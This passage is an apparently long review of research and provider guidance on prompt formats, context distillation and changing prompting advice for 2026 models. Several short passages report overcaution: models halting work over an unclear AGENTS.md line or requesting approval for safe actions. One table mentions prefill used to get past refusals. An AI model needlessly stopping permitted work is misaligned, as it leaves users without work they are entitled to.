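Rephrasing a question usually doesn't change the kind of answer it requires. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the kind of answer too. They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and had language models rewrite each one as a true/false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Each format had three paraphrases, and a model had to get at least two right to be credited with solving the question in that format.

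They then trained GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. The "mixed" version below was trained on a random 30% of the training questions in all four formats and on the others only as multiple choice. The multiple-choice version had the same number of training examples as the mixed one, and the full version had about twice as many.

| Training | Multiple choice (%) | True/false (%) | Fill-in (%) | Open (%) | All four solved (%) |
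|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Mixed | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All formats, every question | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Training on one prompt format improved performance on that format but barely helped with the others, and it made fill-in answers worse. Training on a mix of formats gave better results with the same amount of training, so the improvement came from the variety of formats.

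The last column reflects accuracy as well as consistency, since a model can't solve more questions in all four formats than in the hardest one. A fairer measure of consistency is the share of questions solved as fill-ins that the model also solved in the other three formats. This share rises from 49% with no training to 60% with full training. Multiple-choice training alone raises it to 53%, mainly because that model is better at multiple choice. Training on all four formats did make the model more consistent, though by less than the rise from 12.1% to 19.6% suggests.

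Little of this improvement carried over to BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult reasoning tasks. Full training raised accuracy there by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 0.1 on true/false and 1.2 on open questions. Training on multiple choice alone did slightly better on multiple choice and true/false, but it lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points. The large gains came on new questions from the same sources and in the same four formats used in training.

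A larger model also started out more consistent. Before any of this training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats, more than the 9B model did after full training. Full training raised the larger model's share to 31.1%, so the method still helped, but the effect of size is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to much larger ones.

### Building a prompt into the weights

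A developer who always uses the same prompt doesn't need a model that handles every phrasing. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes such a prompt, made up of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt made the base models behave like an assistant, but it left only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once.

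Training a model on the prompt itself teaches it to produce text like the prompt, when the aim is to produce what comes after it. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has these numbers in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on them learns to produce such sequences starting from 1.

Their alternative, context distillation, trains the model to match its own prompted behaviour. The loss is:

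L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

The original model p₀ reads the prompt C and some other text X, while the model in training, p_θ, reads only X. In the worked example from the theory section, distilling the "Q: … A:" layout would raise the chance of an answer to the bare question from 40% to 92%.

Askell and colleagues put the prompt before many samples, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from questions and answers on Stack Exchange. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on each sample and stored the 50 most probable tokens at every position, along with their probabilities. They then trained models of all sizes to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

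The distilled models kept most of the prompt's effect. They produced about as little toxic text as the prompted models and did about as well on many of the other tests. People who compared the two preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of a small loss. Both versions did slightly worse than the original model at predicting the last word of a passage.

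In that word-prediction test, changing the punctuation and spacing of the passages altered the models' scores far more than adding the prompt did, and the prompt didn't narrow the gap between formats. A prompt that makes a model act as a good assistant doesn't necessarily make it less sensitive to layout, so distilling the prompt into the model may not do so either.

Meta used a related idea in 2023 to make Llama 2's chat models keep following an instruction, such as a role, throughout a conversation. It generated conversations with the instruction attached to every user message, then removed it from all but the first message before training. The model learned to respond as if every message still included the instruction. Developers can still choose the instruction, whereas context distillation fixes one in the weights.

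### Distilling system prompts in 2026

In the original method, the model learns from text it didn't write, so it may make a mistake of its own and reach a point its training never covered. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the model write its own response without the prompt. A second copy, the teacher, has the prompt and gives its probabilities for each token of that response. They also reverse the KL divergence to KL(p_θ ‖ p_teacher), which penalizes the model mainly for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

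They tested the method on system prompts that other researchers had optimized for medical questions and for recognizing harmful content. The table shows accuracy on 500 medical questions:

| Model | No prompt (%) | With system prompt (%) | Original distillation (%) | New distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
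| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

Both kinds of distilled model did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. A student that only copied its teacher shouldn't outperform it. In similar experiments on mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues point out that the distilled model had been trained on extra questions. They also reported the saved version with the highest test accuracy in those experiments, which favours the trained model. The gains therefore probably come partly from ordinary training on the task and partly from the prompt.

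The new method also did less damage to performance on other tasks. After Ye and colleagues distilled the harmful-content prompt into Qwen2.5-3B, the model kept its accuracy on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher than one trained with the original method.

Distillation can give a smaller model the benefit of a prompt that doesn't help when the smaller model is prompted with it directly. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write notes on general lessons from mathematics problems it had attempted, and adding these notes to its prompt improved its results. Adding the same notes to the prompts of smaller Qwen3 models could lower their results. But the smaller models improved when they learned from the 8B model while it had the notes in its prompt. Some of that improvement may come from learning from a stronger model rather than from the notes.

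PRISM, the method from the role experiments, extends the idea by distilling a role only where the role seems to help. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to image generators, so that a short request has the effect of a longer, refined prompt.

### When the prompt comes back

The main drawback of distillation is that it makes a lasting change. A developer can read a system prompt, edit one line and use the new version at once, but after distillation the same edit requires more training, and nobody can check the instructions by reading the weights.

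Even restoring the original prompt can make a distilled model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts in 14 set-ups covering medical questions, harmful content, simple games and mathematics. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. In some of the others, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the model hadn't fully absorbed it.

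Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which trains the model only without the prompt and does not constrain its behaviour with the prompt. The Bayesian account suggests another possible reason. If distillation has already shifted the prior towards the kind of text the prompt is meant to produce, supplying the prompt again counts the same evidence twice and may shift the model too far in that direction.

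Their remedy is an extra penalty, KL(without prompt ‖ with prompt), which keeps the distilled model's answers similar in both cases. This also limits how much restoring the prompt can change the chance of a correct answer:

average change in probability ≤ √(½ · average KL)

For example, an average divergence of 0.02 allows an average change of at most 10 percentage points. With the penalty, restoring the prompt overturned fewer correct answers in 12 of the 14 set-ups. Across all 14, the share of correct answers overturned was an average of 7.2 percentage points lower.

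The language models in both 2026 studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and each prompt served one narrow task. A system prompt for a general assistant may contain many rules for different situations, some of them rare. These experiments don't test whether distillation would preserve a rule that seldom comes up in the training questions.

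## What providers' own documents show

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which run many of the largest commercial models, publish prompting guides for each new model and engineering posts about their own products. They have to keep developers' applications working from one model to the next, so changes in their advice are a sign of which prompt formats have stopped helping and which still cause trouble. This evidence comes from systems in daily use, but it includes few numbers and almost no controlled comparisons.

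### Settings that replace prompt wording

Developers who use a hosted model rarely have to apply a chat template. The sample code in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide to its current models, puts the system prompt and the user's message in separate fields, and Anthropic's software adds the markers. This prevents most of the template faults described earlier, although developers who run open models themselves can still introduce them.

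Tool use has brought new formatting rules, though. When a model asks for a tool, such as a web search, the developer's program runs it and sends back the result. Google warns in *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that adding instructions after the result, as a separate part of the message, can lower output quality. It tells developers to put them at the end of the result's text instead, after two line breaks. If the name on a result didn't match the request, one of Google's interfaces usually returned an empty reply and no error, much like the silent failures from a wrong chat template. Post-training may have taught the models one layout for tool results, but Google doesn't give the cause.

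Schema-constrained output has replaced many tricks for getting JSON or a fixed label. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the allowed fields and values. Software usually enforces it by removing, at each step, every token that would break the schema and rescaling the rest:

p′(w) = p(w) / Σᵥ p(v) if w is allowed, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over the allowed tokens v. Suppose a model labelling a review gives "positive" a probability of 0.20, "negative" 0.10 and "neutral" 0.05, and the remaining 0.65 goes to openings such as "The review". If the schema allows only the three labels, their probabilities become 57%, 29% and 14%. This prevents unreadable answers, which caused many of the format effects in the earlier measurements. But "positive" is still twice as likely as "negative", so the schema can't correct a wrong judgement.

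In *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI tells developers to take schema definitions out of the prompt where possible and use Structured Outputs instead. Anthropic suggests first asking for the structure in plain words, because its newer models can reliably match complex schemas when told to. But it also lists JSON output as one of the things that changed in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, so prompting alone is still not completely reliable.

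Developers used to add "think step by step" to a prompt so that a model would write out its reasoning. An effort setting has largely replaced that phrase. Google introduced its version, called thinking_level, with Gemini 3 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). GPT-5.6 has six levels, from "none" to "max". Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with a simple prompt that describes the outcome, and Anthropic finds that "think thoroughly" often works better than a plan written by hand.

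The theory section's worked example suggests that the old phrase lost its value because training made reasoning the default, so asking for it adds little. Telling a model not to reason can also fail. When Anthropic told Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating, the model still thought at medium effort and above, so developers have to lower the effort setting instead. On some other Claude models, wording can reduce how often the model thinks.

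OpenAI warns that higher reasoning effort can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searches and worse answers if the prompt's instructions conflict or don't make clear when the model should stop.

All three companies also offer tools that edit old prompts. Anthropic's /doctor command trims the instruction files that its coding agent reads. OpenAI has a command that updates a whole project for a new model family, and Google has a prompt optimizer. With these tools, developers don't have to work out what changed between two models. The companies would have little reason to build them if prompts carried over well between models.

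### The end of prefill

In prefill, a developer writes the start of a chat model's reply and the model continues it, much as people gave GPT-3 the start of a text to continue. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's API returns an error if the last message in a request is a partly written reply. Google tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove prefilled turns. EvoLink (2026), a vendor, reports that Google began rejecting them with Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026.

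Anthropic's explanation is that its models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. Safety may be another reason, since a reply that already begins by agreeing is more likely to continue that way, but Anthropic doesn't mention it. Its guide gives a replacement for each common use:

| What developers used prefill for | Anthropic's replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or a fixed label | A schema, a tool that lists the valid labels, or a plain request with retries |
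| Skipping the introduction | An instruction to respond without one |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages, or information supplied through tools |

Apart from schemas and tools, these replacements for prefill are ordinary requests. They depend on post-training, whereas prefill depended more directly on the model's ability to continue text. They are less certain to work. If the model still occasionally writes an introduction, Anthropic suggests removing it with software.

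The change also limits research. The earlier chat-template experiments used prefill to make Qwen3-8B put its answers in a box. Researchers can still do this with open models, where they control the whole token sequence, but they can't repeat the test on current Claude models.

### Shorter system prompts

Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and similar models. This caused "no measurable loss" on the company's coding evaluations, according to its engineering post *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026).

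The post shows one rule before and after the change. The old system prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. It also banned planning documents unless the user asked for them. The new prompt asks for code that "reads like the surrounding code", with similar comments, naming and style. The two rules lead to much the same result in a project with almost no comments, but if every function in a project opens with a paragraph of explanation, the old rule produces code that doesn't fit.

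Anthropic knew the old rule was sometimes wrong but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. The company says newer models have better judgement. Pretraining may also help, because it teaches a base model to continue the pattern in front of it, as the new rule requires.

The 80% figure overstates how many instructions the models no longer need, because some of the cut text was repetition and some was moved elsewhere. Anthropic moved guidance on code review and verification into "skills", separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, and instructions for using tools into the tools' own descriptions.

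"No measurable loss" also depends on what the evaluations could detect. If a test has 500 tasks and the model passes 80% of them, chance can produce a difference of about 5 points between two independent runs. A test that only checks whether code works would miss badly judged comments, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic's post doesn't give the size or content of its evaluations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives similar advice. It explains that old prompts often describe every step because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra detail can add noise or make answers mechanical, so OpenAI recommends starting again with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over every old instruction. Developers can even leave out the current date, because the model already has it.

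In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI reports that leaner prompts produced a gain of 10% to 15% in "a sample of internal coding-agent eval runs". Total tokens fell by 41% to 66% and cost by 33% to 67%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. Vaughan (2026), in *Outcome-First Prompting*, repeats the 10% to 15% figure and dates the advice to 9 July 2026, the day the model launched.

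It is unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A score of 60 would rise to 66–69 in the first case and 70–75 in the second. Some of the savings may also come directly from shortening the prompt. An agent that takes 20 steps and reads a 10,000-token system prompt at each one reads 200,000 tokens of instructions. Cutting the prompt to 2,000 tokens reduces that total by 160,000, even if the agent does the same work.

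Eliav's experiment, described earlier, is better evidence that long lists of rules cause problems, because it varied the number of rules for the same model. More rules give a model more chances to fail, but if each rule had stayed as easy to follow as it was in essays with 10 rules, and failures had been independent, Claude Sonnet 5 would still have followed all 80 in about 61% of essays. It never did, so adding rules seems to have made each one harder to follow. That supports cutting only the rules that an application doesn't need.

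### When instructions work too well

Older Claude models sometimes failed to use a tool when they should have, so developers wrote instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, and that this wording can now make them use tools too often. It recommends giving the same instruction without the emphasis.

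An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a tool is useful for 60% of requests, and emphatic wording multiplies the odds of using it by 16. An older model that uses the tool for 10% of requests rises to 64%, which is about right. A newer model that already uses it for 60% rises to 96%, which is far too often, because training had already fixed the underuse that the wording was meant to correct. Distilled models can have a similar problem when developers restore their original prompt.

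OpenAI likewise tells developers to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required fields. In its general prompt guide for cloud customers, Google advises against emotional pressure. Threatening that something very bad will happen if the answer is wrong helped with some early models, but it no longer does and often makes the results worse.

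OpenAI's newest flagship family has the same trade-off. OpenAI says in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than the company's earlier models but is also more sensitive to instructions in skills and in AGENTS.md, a file in which developers leave guidance for coding agents. An unclear or conflicting line in one of these files can make the model stop work early. OpenAI "strongly" recommends checking every such file the model can read. It also suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's, and asking it to quote the line that made it pause.

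As models get better at following instructions, the exact layout of a prompt may matter less, while contradictions and forgotten rules matter more, because the model is less likely to ignore a bad instruction. Anthropic found such contradictions in its own use of Claude Code, where a single request could contain instructions both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so.

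Models' defaults keep changing, so developers can't rely on one set of corrections. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as proactive and advises developers to limit what it may do without approval. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask, so OpenAI supplies wording that encourages it to continue. GPT-5.6 also tends to be concise, while GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed answers with lists and tables. A prompt written to correct GPT-5.6's defaults could therefore exaggerate GPT-6 Astra's.

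### How the advice on roles changed

In a 2025 guide, Anthropic called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude". It claimed a role could greatly improve performance on complex work such as legal analysis and financial modelling, and gave two examples but no measurements.

The legal example shows why this was weak evidence. Without a role, Claude found a software contract fairly standard. Given the role of general counsel at a large technology company, it advised against signing. But the second prompt also explained that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion, so the role wasn't the only change. The two replies also contradict each other about the contract's terms. In one, the company keeps ownership of its modifications, and in the other, the vendor gains joint ownership. Anthropic doesn't provide the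 contract's text, so readers can't check which reply, if either, is correct.

By November 2026, Anthropic's guide covered roles in only two sentences and a code sample. That passage now says a role focuses the model's "behavior and tone" and no longer claims that roles improve accuracy. The narrower claim fits the research better, including the Wharton tests in which expert roles rarely improved accuracy. But Anthropic doesn't explain the change and may simply have shortened the guide.

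Roles remain common in recommended prompts. OpenAI's template for GPT-5.5 opens with one or two sentences on the model's "function, context, and job", followed by a separate section on personality. Google's sample template also begins with a persona, such as a maths teacher. These roles often serve a different purpose from the expert labels in the accuracy tests. "You answer customers' questions about a bank's mobile app" specifies the task, whereas "You are a physicist" adds little to a question that is clearly about physics. Providers can therefore be right to recommend a short role even if expert labels don't improve accuracy.

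### Where prompt format still matters

Anthropic's November 2026 guide links to nine separate guides for particular models or pairs of models, and some common advice works differently across models. Asking Claude to check its answer usually catches errors, but Claude Opus 5 already checks its work, so the request can make it waste time. Instructions to use fewer lists and less bold text are useful on many Claude models, but on Claude Fable 5.1 they can remove structure that an answer needs. Anthropic tells developers to treat advice that names one model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

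A prompt's formatting can also carry over into the reply. Anthropic notes that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the answer. A base model continues in the style of the text before it, and some of this tendency seems to survive tuning. The theory predicts this for behaviors that preference training neither rewards nor penalizes.

An example in Google's *Prompt design strategies* shows the effects of both pretraining and instruction tuning. The prompt asks for an essay outline about hummingbirds and supplies the first heading. Gemini begins with "Okay, here is an outline", like an assistant answering a request, and then continues the outline in the layout it was given. Google still introduces its models as a kind of advanced autocompletion. Its cloud guide says that the order of a prompt's parts, their labels and the separators between them can all affect the answer.

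Advice on worked examples is inconsistent. Google recommended in June 2026 that developers always include a few, with the same tags, spaces and line breaks in each. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they also improve accuracy. But in its July post about Claude Code, Anthropic says examples of how to use tools now restrict what its newest models try. It recommends instead designing the tool so that its use is obvious, for instance by listing "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" as the only states of a task.

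These positions are partly compatible. An example makes similar outputs more likely, which helps when the developer wants every answer to look the same. In one of Google's tests, Gemini turned a restaurant order into JSON and included a zero for every item the customer hadn't ordered. Given a single example, it left those items out. This effect is a drawback when an agent has to work out its own approach to an unfamiliar task. But Anthropic also recommends examples for guiding how a model reasons, so the two documents still partly disagree.

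Providers also disagree about repetition. OpenAI says to state each instruction once, because repeating a phrase such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions. Google's sample template ends with a recap of the main instructions, although the checklist in the same guide lists redundant instructions as a possible fault.

Exact wording still matters enough that Anthropic writes some prompt instructions for developers. It recommends a block of instructions for applications where people may ask about children's medicine, and tells developers to copy it exactly. Anthropic provides different versions for different models, which would be unnecessary if all of them responded to the same wording in the same way. It also warns that a similar block about payments can change how Claude handles ordinary work, and that this block guides the model but doesn't enforce anything.

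Long prompts still have a use with the newest models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 suggests 11 blocks of prompt text, covering when to ask questions, how to write, when to delegate work and how much to test. One lists stock phrases for the model to avoid. All 11 adjust behaviour that GPT-6 Astra learned in training, and a developer who is happy with the defaults can leave them out.

### Why these sources can't isolate a cause

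Anthropic's result with Claude Code compares a long prompt and a short one on new models. To learn whether the new models made the old rules unnecessary, we would also need both prompts on an older model. The scores below are invented:

| Model and prompt | If the rules helped the old model | If the rules never helped |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, long prompt | 70 | 70 |
| Old model, short prompt | 60 | 70 |
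| New model, long prompt | 80 | 80 |
| New model, short prompt | 80 | 80 |

"No measurable loss" is consistent with both columns. Anthropic says that older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule, which supports the first column, but only for that rule, and it gives no figures. OpenAI's gain from leaner prompts is also ambiguous, because the company doesn't report how an earlier model would have scored with the shorter prompts. The long ones may always have been harmful.

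Claude Code gained new tools, automatic memory and skills while its system prompt shrank, and some of these may have replaced the deleted instructions. OpenAI's advice on leaner prompts combines cuts to repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so its figures don't show which kind of cut helped.

Even a complete comparison of old and new models wouldn't show which stage of training was responsible for the differences between them. Newer models may have learned better judgement from pretraining, or post-training may have included more varied templates. A provider could also have used context distillation to build parts of its system prompt into the weights. The guides don't give enough detail about training to show which of these explanations is right.

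Providers also judge their own products, using evaluations that outsiders can't inspect. They choose which results to publish, and they have a commercial reason to present each new model as easier to use. Their general claims of improvement are therefore weaker evidence than their warnings, since a company gains little by admitting that its best model may stop work because of a stray line in a file, or that its old prompts contradicted one another.

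Developers can get clearer evidence for their own applications. OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. Since the model stays the same, any change in the results that is larger than chance must come from what the developer removed.
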